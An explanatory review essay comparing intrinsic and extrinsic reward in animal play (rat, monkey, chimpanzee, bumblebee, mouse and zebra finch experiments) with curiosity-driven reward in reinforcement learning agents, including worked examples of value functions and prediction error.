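# Intrinsic and extrinsic reward in animal play and in reinforcement learning agents

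## What do play, reward, intrinsic and extrinsic mean here?

Play is behaviour, such as chasing, wrestling, leaping and handling objects, that animals and people engage in without an immediate need. It takes time and energy, and nobody feeds or pays the player for it. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions maximize a number called the reward. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have built agents that receive reward for encountering something new, or for getting better at predicting or controlling their surroundings. They have often modelled these agents on animal curiosity and play.

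It is hard to judge whether the model fits when people in different fields use its main words differently. To a dog trainer, a reward is a biscuit. A neuroscientist may mean the biscuit or the activity it triggers in the dog's brain, and an engineer means a number in a computer's memory. "Intrinsic" is more confusing still, because psychologists and engineers both use it as a technical term but mean different things by it.

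### Play and exploration

Most people can tell when a dog is playing. In *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, Burghardt (2010) argued that they do this by attributing their own feelings to the dog, which is little help in recognising play in a turtle or a fish. He found that existing definitions were vague, anthropomorphic or limited to some kinds of play, so he drew up five criteria. A behaviour counts as play only if it meets each of the five in at least one respect.

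1. The behaviour is not fully functional in the form or setting in which it appears. Some part of it, or the thing it aims at, does nothing for the animal's survival at that moment. A kitten that catches a ball has caught no meal.
2. It is spontaneous, voluntary, intentional, pleasurable, rewarding, reinforcing or done for its own sake. Nobody has to make the kitten chase the ball.
3. It differs from the serious version in structure or timing. The animal leaves out the ending, exaggerates, fumbles, starts unusually early in life, or changes the order or target of the movements. The kitten stalks and pounces, and the killing bite never comes.
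4. The animal repeats it, in a similar but not rigidly fixed form, during at least part of its development. A caged animal's pacing, always along the same line, would fail here.
5. It starts when the animal is adequately fed, healthy and free of serious stress, and when feeding, mating or escape do not compete with it. Mild stress, boredom included, may even encourage it.

More behavior qualifies as play under Burghardt's criteria than most people would expect. One example is a young Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington that would grab old shoes and small boxes and shake them as a dog shakes a slipper, without trying to eat them.

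The second criterion joins its items with "or", so a behaviour can meet it by being spontaneous, without any evidence that the animal enjoys it. Burghardt left pleasure and reward out of his one-sentence summary of the criteria because they are hard to establish in animals so unlike ourselves. This is useful for studying whether play depends on reward, because a definition that required reward would make the answer yes before anyone had done an experiment.

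The fifth criterion fits kittens imperfectly. Jane Egan, in a chapter of *Play* (1976), edited by Bruner, Jolly and Sylva, found that depriving cats of food did not change the type or amount of their play with objects, although the animals seemed less lively and less relaxed. She concluded that a cat's play with objects may belong with its feeding behaviour. The criterion may still hold, because a cat that has missed a meal may still count as adequately fed. But the finding is a reason not to treat play as separate from hunting and everything else that matters to a cat.

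Exploration differs from play, though the two often follow each other within a minute. According to Egan, a kitten that meets a new object typically sniffs or pats it first. If the pat makes the object roll, the kitten may crouch and pounce. The kitten is exploring when it sniffs the object to find out what it is, and playing when it pounces. *Young Children's Interaction with Science Exhibits* (Rennie and McClafferty, 1997) quotes the psychologist Corinne Hutt, who described the difference as two questions in a child's mind: "what can this object do?" for exploration, and "What can I do with this object?" for play.

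Hutt watched investigation turn into play. In an experiment that Bruner and colleagues reprinted, she gave nursery school children aged three to five a red metal box with a lever on top, in a room that also held five familiar toys. Each child had six ten-minute sessions. When the lever made no sound, the children handled the box less from session to session, and nearly all of their handling was investigation. When the lever could ring a bell and sound a buzzer, they handled the box more each session until the fifth, even though investigation fell steadily throughout. The increase came from play, such as patting the lever repeatedly, leaning on it to keep the bell ringing while looking round the room, or running about with a toy truck and ringing the bell on every lap. As play took over, the children's intent expressions relaxed. One boy who began his game early never found the buzzer. If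 a child stumbled on a new property of the box during a game, the child began investigating again.

So exploration fades as the object becomes familiar, and play can begin at about that point. This complicates a simple analogy with artificial agents, since a reward for novelty seems to model exploration but gives no obvious reason for the laps with the truck. Exploration and play are not sharply separated, however. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a review of how tool use may have begun, points out that exploring an object passes easily into playing with it and back again, and that neither brings any direct extrinsic reward. A child on her fifth lap may also still be learning about her own steering, even if she is no longer learning about the bell.

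### Reinforcement learning in one hallway

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes reinforcement learning as a step-by-step exchange between an agent and its environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the agent receives a reward signal, a single number that scores how things are going. The agent's job is to improve its policy, the rule that links states to actions, so that it collects more reward over time.

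For example, a hungry kitten might have to find its way from the bedroom through the hall and the kitchen door to a bowl of food. The states are the places, and the actions are to go forward, go back or stay put. The reward signal is 1 on the step that brings the kitten to the food and 0 on every other step.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all the reward signals still to come. Usually later ones count for less. A discount factor, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, scales reward down for every step of delay, so that

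return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the reward at the bowl is worth 1 from the kitchen door (one step away), 0.9 from the hall and 0.81 from the bedroom. The agent starts without these figures and has to estimate them. Its table or formula of estimates is called the value function, V. V(hall) is its current estimate of the expected return from the hall.

The guesses improve through the reward prediction error, which compares what the agent expected on leaving a state s with what it found on arriving in the next state, s′:

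prediction error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the kitten has learned that the kitchen door is a good place to be, so V(door) = 1, but has learned nothing about the hall, so V(hall) = 0. It wanders from the hall to the door and finds no food there, so r = 0. The prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The step turned out better than expected, even though the kitten ate nothing. The kitten raises V(hall) by some fraction of the error and becomes more likely to take that step again. After enough walks, V(hall) settles near 0.9 and the error shrinks toward zero.

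A reinforcement learner handles delayed reward, a reward signal that arrives long after the action that led to it, by passing some of each state's value back to the state before. The agent can then learn from each step without waiting for the final outcome. Barto's example is an early move in backgammon that sets up a win much later. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, could in effect reward such a move at once, because the move raised the program's estimate of its chance of winning.

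### Primary and secondary reward

The kitchen door in the example has become a secondary reward. It predicts food, so reaching it strengthens whatever the kitten did just before. A primary reward doesn't have to be learned this way, because evolution built it into the animal or a designer built it into the program. Eating when hungry is the standard case.

Barto, following the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, makes a distinction that people don't make in ordinary speech. He uses "reward" for the object or event that an animal comes back for, and "reward signal" for what the brain produces in response. The fish in the bowl is a reward. The reward signal is the brain activity that corresponds to the number r, and it can be large or small for the same fish.

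In the 1940s and early 1950s, Clark Hull held that animals are rewarded by the reduction of bodily needs such as hunger, thirst or pain, and that anything else becomes rewarding by association with it. On this theory, play could only be a secondary reward. Barto explains why most psychologists stopped applying the theory to curiosity and related motives. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with food or comfort. A secondary reward also loses its power if the primary one stops following it, while the chance to explore remains rewarding without that reinforcement. Harry Harlow's finding that monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without a food reward was further evidence against the theory. Most of this evidence concerns exploring and manipulating, though, so it applies to play in Burghardt's sense only by extension.

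Both primary and secondary rewards can therefore be extrinsic or intrinsic. Food is a primary extrinsic reward. Money is a secondary extrinsic reward, because people have to learn what it is good for. If Barto is right, novelty can be a primary intrinsic reward, and the cupboard where toys are kept might become a secondary reward because it predicts a game.

### Two uses of "intrinsic"

In psychology, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe reasons for acting. Barto quotes Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, who define intrinsic motivation as "doing something because it is inherently interesting or enjoyable". Extrinsic motivation means doing something for a specific outcome, such as a prize or a wage.

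In machine learning the word describes how a program calculates a number. An intrinsic reward is one that the program computes from the agent's own experience: what it has seen before, what it expected, what it can bring about. An extrinsic reward comes from the task. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give a clear early case. Their agent lived in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey that cried out under the right conditions. Whenever the light or the sound changed, the agent received an intrinsic reward of

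constant × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the agent's own model had given to that event. With the constant set to 1, a light that comes on against all expectation (p = 0) earns 1. Once the agent can predict it with 90 per cent confidence, the same light earns 0.1. The agent repeated a new effect until it could produce it reliably, the reward dwindled, and it went on to something else.

Two agents could thus flick the same switch in the same room and receive different rewards because they had different histories. In backgammon, by contrast, a beginner and an expert would both receive a reward of 1 for winning. The designers still influenced rewards in the playroom by deciding in advance that only changes of light and sound would count as interesting events.

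The two uses often overlap, but they can differ widely. Someone who plays chess for love of the game is intrinsically motivated and tries hard to win, while a program that receives 1 for each win has an extrinsic reward. A child on a swing for the hundredth time is doing it for its own sake, yet a formula like the one in the playroom would give her almost no reward, since she knows exactly what the swing will do. A program can also have an intrinsic reward in the engineers' sense without anyone supposing that it enjoys itself. Barto remarks that standard reinforcement learning makes no reference to feelings of pleasantness.

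Extrinsic reward is reward for a specific outcome separable from the activity, such as food, money or a game score. Intrinsic reward is reward for the activity itself, or for what the agent learns or controls through it. The definition of intrinsic reward needs both parts to cover animal play and reinforcement learning, so anyone comparing an animal with a program has to check which part applies to each.

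### Why "inside or outside the body" does not work

It would be simpler to define extrinsic rewards as those from outside the animal and intrinsic rewards as those from within, but reinforcement learning would then have no room for intrinsic reward if the agent is the animal. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning, which seems to invite this definition, has one box for the agent and another for the environment. The environment contains a "critic", which computes the reward signal and sends it to the agent, so all reward would come from outside the animal.

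In Chentanez and colleagues' version of the diagram, the agent is only the part of the animal that learns from reward, and the environment has two parts. The external environment is the world beyond the skin. The internal environment is everything else inside the animal, including its hunger, hormones and memories. Sensations pass from the external environment to the internal one, where the critic turns them into reward signals. Chentanez and colleagues write that "the critic is in an animal's head". The agent receives the reward signals and information about the current state, and sends back decisions, which the body carries out as actions. A pat on the head is still a reward, but it becomes a reward signal only after the animal's nervous system has processed it.

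Since every reward signal arises inside the animal, where the signal comes from cannot separate intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Barto also rejected separating them by whether an outside event or inner activity alone triggers the signal, because both kinds of reward involve both. Water, for example, rewards a thirsty animal far more than one that has just drunk. Barto describes an experiment by S. O. Mollenauer in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When tested well fed, they ran more slowly right away, before they had any chance to find the food less rewarding. The pull of food, the textbook extrinsic reward, therefore depends on the rat's state. Curiosity, meanwhile, usually needs something outside the animal to be curious about, such as a kitten's ball.

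Barto does grant that the internal environment plays different roles in intrinsic and extrinsic reward. Whether a noise is surprising depends on what the animal expected, and therefore on its memory and beliefs, whereas the reward of food depends more on the condition of its body. He doubts that there is a sharp boundary between the two and prefers a continuum, ordered by how directly a reward bears on evolutionary success. For most purposes he is content with the psychologists' definition.

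The redrawn diagram also shows that reinforcement learning can handle intrinsic reward. The prediction error is calculated the same way wherever the reward, r, comes from. A designer can therefore make r depend on the agent's memory, its model of the world, or even its current value function without changing the rest of the learning algorithm.

### What triggers a reward, what it teaches, why it exists

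A kitten pounces on a ball because the ball moved, perhaps to find out how to catch things, and because its ancestors hunted. These explanations answer different questions, so people don't have to choose between them, though they often argue as if they did.

The trigger is whatever sets off the reward signal. In Egan's observations, movement brought on crouching and pouncing, and fur was the most effective stimulus for biting. These features trigger behaviour, but watching a cat cannot show whether they also trigger a reward signal. What the reward teaches is the change it leaves in the learner, such as a higher value for balls, better timing, some knowledge of how round things roll, or possibly nothing useful. Why the reward exists is a historical question, about the evolution of cats or, for a program, the designer's reasons for including that reward.

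The answers can differ even for food. Barto notes that animals will eat eagerly even when the food has no apparent effect on any bodily need. The taste is enough to trigger eating, whatever purpose the liking for it served in the past. Likewise, a kitten's liking for moving objects could exist because it once led cats to mice, even if a kitten in a flat mainly learns from it how a ping-pong ball bounces off a skirting board.

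Each question also needs its own evidence. Researchers can look for the trigger by changing the ball. They can study what play teaches by comparing the later skills of animals that did and did not have the chance to play. Explaining why the reward exists requires comparing species or generations, or simulating competition between whole reward systems. The familiar claim that kittens play in order to learn to hunt combines these questions, and a good experiment on one may not answer the others.

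It also obscures the difference between delayed reward and delayed benefit. The food at the end of the hallway is a delayed reward. The signal arrives late, but the value function can still pass credit for it back to the bedroom. If pouncing on balls at ten weeks helps a cat raise more young three years later, that is a delayed benefit, and the cat may never receive a reward signal that shows which pounces helped.

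## Do animals find play rewarding?

To test whether something rewards an animal, researchers make access to it depend on what the animal does. The animal may have to press a lever, return to the place where it last found the thing, or learn an arbitrary rule. An animal that does any of these is treating the thing as a reward, but may not enjoy it. Vanderschuren (2010) points out in *How the Brain Makes Play Fun* that reinforcement implies only that behaviour is repeated, and that researchers can't ask a chimpanzee whether it is enjoying itself.

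### Puzzles and windows

The classic experiments used monkeys. In *Learning Motivated by a Manipulation Drive* (1950), Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer left a mechanical puzzle, fastened with a pin, a hook and a hasp, in the cages of four rhesus monkeys for twelve days. The monkeys got nothing for opening it, but they learned to undo the parts in the right order and did far better than four monkeys whose puzzles had been left in the cage already taken apart. When the experimenters then put food inside the puzzle, the trained monkeys got worse at it. Psychologists later ran related experiments in which they paid people for doing things they already liked.

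Robert Butler, who worked with Harlow, showed that monkeys would also work for the chance to look at something. In *Discrimination Learning by Rhesus Monkeys to Visual-Exploration Motivation* (1953), he shut a monkey in an opaque box with two small doors marked in different colours. The door of one colour opened when pushed and gave the monkey a short look at the laboratory. The monkeys learned which colour to push and kept pushing for hours. When Butler later varied the view, monkeys opened the door more often to see another monkey than to see food.

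Hull's theory that all reward comes from bodily needs does not easily explain either result. The monkeys had no bodily need that a hasp or a view could meet. The puzzle had never led to food, so it is not obvious how it could have become a secondary reward. If the monkeys had learned elsewhere that handling objects brings food, twelve days of opening an empty puzzle should have weakened the habit. Adding food should then have strengthened it again, but the food did the opposite.

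One way to save the theory was to add drives, one for manipulating and another for looking. The title of the 1950 paper takes this approach. But if the only evidence for a manipulation drive is that monkeys manipulate things, the drive explains very little. It is simpler to say that manipulating and looking can be primary rewards. Boredom may complicate this, since these monkeys lived in bare cages and may have valued a puzzle more than a monkey in a forest would. Even so, the puzzle would still be a reward, just as food is a reward even though hungry animals value it more.

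### Play against food

Some of the clearest figures on play itself, as opposed to exploration, come from a chimpanzee experiment by Mason, Saxon and Sharpe (1963), which Vanderschuren describes. One lever brought food and the other brought a person, who either petted the chimpanzee or played with it by vigorous tickling, pulling and pushing. The chimpanzees chose play over a favourite food, such as a grape, 40 per cent of the time before their morning meal and almost 70 per cent of the time an hour after it. In a second experiment, fed chimpanzees chose play and fruit equally often, and chose play over ordinary chow 80 per cent of the time. The chimpanzees also chose play more often than petting, so the desire for company alone does not explain their choices.

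Young rats make similar choices. Humphreys and Einon (1981), also in Vanderschuren's review, put three-week-old rats in a T-shaped maze with a different partner at each end. About 80 per cent of the time, the rats chose a partner that was free to play over one under a wire mesh. In another version, both partners were free, and one had received a drug that stops rats playing but leaves them otherwise friendly. The rats chose the playful partner on 60 to 80 per cent of runs.

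In *The effects of early social isolation on the motivation for social play* (1992), Ikemoto and Panksepp gave rats a choice between company and food. Hungry, isolated rats slightly preferred company, and rats that had lived alone since they were fifteen days old clearly preferred it. They concluded that the motivation for rough-and-tumble play is relatively independent of earlier learning. This is what one would expect if play is a primary reward, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that rats value play because they associate it with food or warmth.

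Calcagnetti and Schechter (1992) used a place-preference test, which measures where an animal spends its time once the reward is gone. The apparatus has two chambers that look, feel and smell different. In one, each rat repeatedly met a playful partner. In the other, it met a partner given scopolamine, a drug that makes rats stop playing. When the rats could later move freely between the chambers, they spent more time in the one where they had played.

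In one of several follow-ups that Vanderschuren reports, Crowder and Hutto (1992) found the place preference only in rats that had been free to enter the social chamber, not in rats that the experimenters placed there. This fits the common idea that play has to be voluntary. However, rats can form some preference for a place where they have met another rat without any rough-and-tumble, so the test results may reflect the appeal of company as well as play.

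Researchers disagree about how much the result depends on isolation. In most of these experiments, they isolated the rats first to make them more eager to play. Douglas, Varlinskaya and Spear (2004) found equally strong preferences in isolated and group-housed young rats. In a 2009 study by Vanderschuren's group, only isolated rats showed a robust preference, and he could not explain the discrepancy. Van Den Berg, Pijlman and colleagues (1999) had also found that group housing made social contact much less attractive. Experiments on rats that have spent a week alone may therefore overestimate how rewarding play is for rats living with siblings.

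Lever pressing shows how hard an animal will work for a chance to play. In *Opioid modulation of social play reward in juvenile rats*, Achterberg, van Swieten and colleagues (2019) trained young male rats to press a lever that opened an automatic door to a partner. The first minute together required one press. Later minutes required 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 25 presses, and so on, until the rat failed to earn another minute within ten minutes. The last number of presses it completed to earn a minute is called the breakpoint. Before the drug tests began, each rat had to earn at least six minutes a day, or at least 34 presses, for three days in a row. A second lever did nothing, and the rats pressed it much less.

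The method can also detect differences between animals. In *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour*, male rats that lacked Neurexin1α pressed more than ordinary rats and reached a higher breakpoint.

### Hide-and-seek and rolling balls

For *Behavioral and Neural Correlates of Hide-and-Seek in Rats* (2019), Reinhold, Sanguinetti-Scheck and colleagues taught adolescent rats to play hide-and-seek with a human. All six rats learned to seek, and five also learned to hide. When a rat found the experimenter or was found, its reward was tickling and rough play, which comes naturally to young rats. It got no food. Canepa and Ramenghi (2026), in *The neurobiology of play*, quote two details that suggest the rats understood something about the roles. The rats rarely called when hiding, and they preferred opaque boxes to transparent ones when hiding but not when seeking.

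What rewarded the rats is less clear. *Tickling induces reward in adolescent rats* reports that rats will work for tickling, approach the hand that tickles them and prefer the place where it happened. The rats may therefore have played hide-and-seek to get tickled, much as rats press a lever to get food. However, some rats ran off when found and hid again, which delayed the tickling. This suggests that they liked the game too, although they may simply have been starting a chase when they ran from the hand.

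In *Do Bumble Bees Play?* (2022), Dona and colleagues let bumblebees walk from their nest to a feeding area along a path with small wooden balls on either side, fixed on one side and free to roll on the other. The bees could reach the food without touching any balls, but many left the path to roll them, and one bee rolled balls 117 times over the experiment. Younger bees did this more than older ones. In a second experiment, bees had access to two chambers of different colours, one containing balls and the other empty. When they later chose between the two colours with no balls present, they preferred the colour of the chamber that had contained balls.

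The bees' colour preference was tested in the same way that Calcagnetti and Schechter tested their rats, and by the same standard, ball-rolling is rewarding. The test doesn't establish why bees find it rewarding, though rolling may draw on movements they use on flowers. Their preference for a colour shows that the experience had value for them, but not that it felt like anything. The bees are still important evidence about reward because they played alone with objects, and nobody had to isolate them from companions to make them play.

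### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish between wanting, which makes an animal seek a reward and work for it, and liking, the pleasure of having it. People can, for example, crave a cigarette that they no longer enjoy. Research on food and drugs links wanting mainly to dopamine released in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain. It links liking mainly to the brain's own opioids and cannabinoids, which act in the accumbens and in the ventral pallidum next to it. Dopamine may also have a separate role in learning which actions to repeat.

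The lever lets researchers look for the same split between wanting and liking in play. Presses measure wanting. The rats' behavior once the door opens is a looser guide to liking. Observers usually count pouncing, when a rat goes for the nape of its partner's neck, and pinning, when one rat stands over another lying on its back. Achterberg, van Kerkhof and colleagues used this set-up in *Contrasting Roles of Dopamine and Noradrenaline* (2016), before the opioid study. The two studies found the following.

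| Drug | Main action | Work for play | Play once together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBR-12909 | raises dopamine | more | unchanged |
| Methylphenidate, cocaine | raise dopamine and noradrenaline, among others | more | less |
| Atomoxetine | raises noradrenaline | less | less |
| Morphine, moderate dose to both rats | mimics the brain's opioids | unchanged | more |
| Naloxone | blocks opioids | less | less |

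The row for cocaine shows most clearly that working for play and playing can change in opposite directions, since the rats worked harder for a playmate and then played less with it. A second set of drugs showed that these changes had different causes. A dopamine blocker removed the extra work under cocaine and methylphenidate but did not restore play. A drug that blocks one kind of noradrenaline receptor restored play under methylphenidate but did not affect the extra work. So dopamine was driving the rats to seek play, while noradrenaline, at least under methylphenidate, was suppressing play itself.

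Morphine, by contrast, seems to increase play without increasing the work rats do for it. When both rats had 1 mg per kilogram, they pinned and pounced more but did not press the lever more, though this test used only six animals. Three times that dose reduced presses on both levers, probably because it slowed the rats down. Naloxone, however, reduced both work and play, and it stopped rats from forming a preference for the place where they had played. Opioids therefore seem to matter for wanting too. Alternatively, rats on naloxone may have enjoyed their first minutes of play less and so stopped working for more. Vanderschuren also describes an older maze experiment by Normansell and Panksepp (1990), in which neither morphine nor naloxone changed how rats learned to choose the side with play.

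The brain's cannabinoid and opioid systems apparently need each other to boost play. Manduca, Lassalle and colleagues (2016), in *Interacting Cannabinoid and Opioid Receptors in the Nucleus Accumbens Core*, gave rats a drug that slows the breakdown of one of the brain's own cannabinoids, and the rats pounced and pinned more. Infusing either the opioid blocker naloxone or a cannabinoid blocker directly into the core of the accumbens cancelled this effect. The cannabinoid blocker, infused in the same spot, also cancelled the extra play that morphine produced.

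Drugs that directly imitate cannabinoids, however, reduce play. Vanderschuren's explanation is that the brain releases its own cannabinoids only where and when cells are active. A drug that prolongs this release therefore strengthens a signal already present during play, whereas one that activates cannabinoid receptors throughout the brain may leave a rat too confused to play.

Dopamine also does more than the table suggests. Manduca and colleagues cite earlier work in which amphetamine, infused into the nucleus accumbens alone, increased play itself. Blocking dopamine throughout the body reduces play. The distinction between wanting and liking explains much of the drug results, but no single chemical is involved in only one of them.

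### From the accumbens to the pallidum

Cells in the nucleus accumbens send inhibitory signals to the ventral pallidum, which tend to reduce its activity. In *The nucleus accumbens to ventral pallidum pathway regulates social play behavior*, Lee, Anderson and colleagues (2026) first silenced the pallidum with a drug in 15 young rats, which then played less than nine rats given an inactive fluid. The treated rats sniffed and groomed their partners as much as before and wandered more, so the drug had not just made them sleepy or unsociable.

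The researchers then used a virus to make accumbens cells in 13 other rats respond to a particular drug. Infusing the drug into the pallidum stimulated the endings of those cells. The rats played less after the drug than after saline, while littermates without the modified cells played as usual. Normal play thus seems to need the accumbens to reduce its inhibition of the pallidum. In other laboratories, stimulating the same connection made adult rats take less sugar, and suppressing it made mice work harder for food.

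Males and females played about equally in Lee and colleagues' tests, and both interventions reduced play in both sexes. The sexes differed in a genetic marker of recent cell activity. After playing, females had more active cells in the shell, the outer part of the accumbens, than females that had not played. Males had fewer active cells among the shell neurons that connect to the pallidum. Partly different brain mechanisms may therefore produce similar amounts of play in the two sexes. But some of these groups contained only three or four rats, and Lee and colleagues treat the finding as a starting point for further work. They measured how much the rats played but not how hard they would work to play, so the study cannot show whether the pathway is involved in wanting, liking or both.

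### Rats without a cortex

Much of this machinery lies beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which in people handles planning and much of perception. Panksepp and colleagues (1994) removed the cortex from newborn rats and, according to Vanderschuren, found no major disruption of their later play. Rats with smaller injuries to the front of the cortex respond to a pounce in ways that cut the bout short, and adults with damage to one frontal area adapt less to different partners. So rats can play without a cortex, though it apparently helps them play well with others. These findings don't show whether a rat without a cortex would still press a lever for a playmate.

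The periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region also involved in defence and vocal calls, may help keep play going. In *Play and Tickling Responses Map to the Lateral Columns of the Rat Periaqueductal Gray* (2023), Gloveli and colleagues recorded cells there that responded to both tickling and play. When they blocked activity in the region, the rats played less and responded less to tickling.

Games with rules may depend more on the cortex than other kinds of play. Reinhold and colleagues recorded strong activity in the prefrontal cortex of rats playing hide-and-seek, and this activity differed between hiding and seeking. Recordings alone cannot show whether rats need that activity to play the game.

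### Play under strain

Animals sometimes play more in stressful conditions, although one might expect happy animals to play most if play is rewarding. Cordoni and Norscia (2024) collect examples in *Nuancing ‘Emotional’ Social Play*. Among adult horses, the more playful ones had more chronic stress. Kittens, rat pups and young rhesus monkeys have played more after separation from their mothers. Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas often play most in the tense period just before feeding. Cordoni and Norscia conclude that play need not begin in a positive emotional state and may sometimes help animals cope with a bad one.

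This is a good reason not to treat play as a sign that an animal is content, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that play is rewarding. A hungry animal is also in a poor state, and that makes food more rewarding to it. If the apes play before meals because it relieves tension, then part of the reward is relief, which is close to Hull's account of reward. Relief would not explain every case, because acute stress suppresses play in rats, and the chimpanzees in the lever experiment chose play more often once they were no longer hungry.

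The cases also show that inferring reward from play alone is risky in an untested species. Cordoni and Norscia say that observation has so far given only indirect signs of reward, such as pairs that play repeatedly, invitations to play, and signals that prolong a bout. Animals might behave this way because they find play rewarding, but they might also do so out of habit or to manage a rival.

Direct evidence from animals other than rats is sparse and uneven. Chimpanzees have worked for the chance to play, but with human partners. *The role of social isolation in opioid addiction* (Christie, 2021) reports that naltrexone, an opioid blocker, impairs social play in primates, which suggests that primates and rats share some of the chemistry of play. Manduca and colleagues found the same link between opioids and cannabinoids in mice, but the behavior they counted was mostly sniffing, grooming,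 following and crawling over one another. Their results therefore tie this chemistry more clearly to social behavior in general than to play.

Even in rats, the lever and drug studies mostly tested wrestling between young males, often after a period alone. Wrestling involves a partner who responds, and rats lose interest in one who doesn't. A kitten with a ball or a foal galloping round a field has no such partner, so its reward may depend on different triggers and perhaps on a different mix of chemicals. The bumblebees show that an animal can value an activity without a playmate, but a bee's brain is too different from a mammal's to show what happens in a kitten's accumbens.

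## Does the brain learn from unrewarded activity as it learns from food?

An animal that works for the chance to play may still learn nothing from playing. To show that animals learn from play in the way reinforcement learning describes, researchers would have to find a brain signal that acts as a prediction error and show that it changes what the animal does next. For food and drink, dopamine is a strong candidate for this signal.

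In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain closely resembles the reward prediction error. The neurons fire a burst when a reward, or a cue that predicts one, is better than expected, barely respond when it is as good as expected, and briefly fall quiet when it is worse (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009, *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*). They would fire a burst in a kitten that found fish in a bowl it had thought empty, and briefly fall quiet in a kitten that expected food and found its bowl empty.

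Dopamine during unrewarded activity is hard to interpret because a prediction error can be positive even when an animal has eaten nothing. The activity might produce its own reward signal, the animal might expect a reward later, or the dopamine might have nothing to do with reward. In *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, Schultz (2010) reports that some dopamine neurons also respond to physically striking events, to risk and, less often, to punishment.

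### Mice in an empty arena

Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, let mice wander in a dark, featureless arena without rewarding them. A depth camera filmed the mice, and a machine-learning program divided their movements into 37 common "syllables", such as rearing up, turning, grooming or pausing, which typically lasted 0.4 seconds. As the mice moved, an optical fibre measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region that helps combine movements into sequences. The recordings came from 14 mice over 216 sessions.

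Dopamine rose during nearly every syllable, with peaks about as large as those when a mouse ate an unexpected chocolate chip. A mouse reared more often over the next several minutes if the peak during rearing was unusually large, and less often if the peak was small. Behaviour was also less predictable for a few seconds after a large peak.

To find out whether dopamine caused these changes, Markowitz and colleagues used mice whose dopamine neurons released dopamine in response to light. Whenever a mouse performed a chosen syllable, a computer recognised it and switched on a brief pulse of light, adjusted to produce a dopamine peak of natural size. They tested six syllables in each mouse, one at a time. On average the mice performed the chosen syllable more often, and they kept doing so in later sessions without the light. Mice also became faster at a movement when the pulse came only with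 its fastest versions, and slower when it came only with the slowest. The pulse did not immediately trigger movement or make the mice prefer one part of the arena.

These results are good evidence that dopamine can reinforce behaviour without food or any other outside reward. But only some of the mice learned, and the best learners were those whose ordinary behaviour had followed their natural dopamine most closely. Recordings from the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum showed fewer peaks, and these did not predict which syllables the mice would use more.

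It is much less clear what the mice were being reinforced for. Markowitz and colleagues built a reinforcement learning agent that chose each next syllable to collect as much dopamine as possible. After training on the recordings, it moved from syllable to syllable much as the mice did. But they had assumed that dopamine was the reward. A version of the agent that treated dopamine as a prediction error could also fit the data, and the experiment could not show which interpretation was correct.

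Nobody knows what takes the place of reward in the arena. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that the dopamine might be an output of the brain's movement system, or might reflect the mouse's surprise at its own action or at what it sensed while moving. It might also be random fluctuation that the brain mistakes for reward, though they think this unlikely because the mice's behaviour changed in a characteristic way over a session. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a 2025 review, reasonably counts the experiment as strong support for dopamine as a teaching signal without overt reward, but the source of that signal is still unknown. The mice were also exploring more than playing, and some may have been looking for a way out.

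### Practising a song

Success is easier to define in zebra finches. A young male memorises an adult tutor's song, then practises for weeks until he can produce a good copy. He gets no food for singing a note well. While he sings, dopamine neurons send signals to Area X, a brain region songbirds need to learn song.

Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, made adult finches hear errors they had not sung. A loudspeaker played a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over one chosen syllable about 44 per cent of the times a bird sang it. Of the 125 neurons recorded in 26 birds, 17 responded to the errors. Their firing fell by an average of 75 per cent after a distorted syllable and rose by an average of 77 per cent when the distortion could have come but did not. Gadagkar and colleagues confirmed that 14 of the 125 neurons sent signals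 to Area X, and 13 of those 14 responded in this way.

In ten birds, Gadagkar and colleagues distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. Firing rose by 67 per cent when the often-distorted syllable came out clean, but by only 22 per cent when the other did. The response to a good result was thus larger when the bird had more reason to expect a bad one, as it should be if the neurons signal prediction error. However, the dips after distorted syllables were about equally deep for both. In another test, birds that were not singing heard clean and distorted recordings of their own songs, and the neurons' firing did not differ between the two. The snippet therefore affected firing only when it spoiled the bird's own singing, and not just because it was an unpleasant noise.

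In the loudspeaker experiment, the errors were artificial and the birds already knew their songs. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, studied ordinary practice in six young males between 61 and 100 days old. They measured how far each bird's attempt at a syllable was from his eventual adult version, and compared this distance with the average for his previous 11 attempts. Dopamine in Area X rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables they followed, and fell after the worst tenth for all 25.

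The dopamine signal looks like a prediction error because it compares each attempt with recent ones. Suppose a bird's last 11 attempts were on average 10 units from the finished syllable. An attempt at a distance of 8 is an improvement, so dopamine should rise. Two weeks later the bird's average distance may be 6, and the same attempt should now make dopamine fall. A signal that only measured the mismatch with the finished song would be the same on both days. Kasdin and colleagues found that the quality of the present attempt, minus a weighted average of earlier ones, predicted dopamine well.

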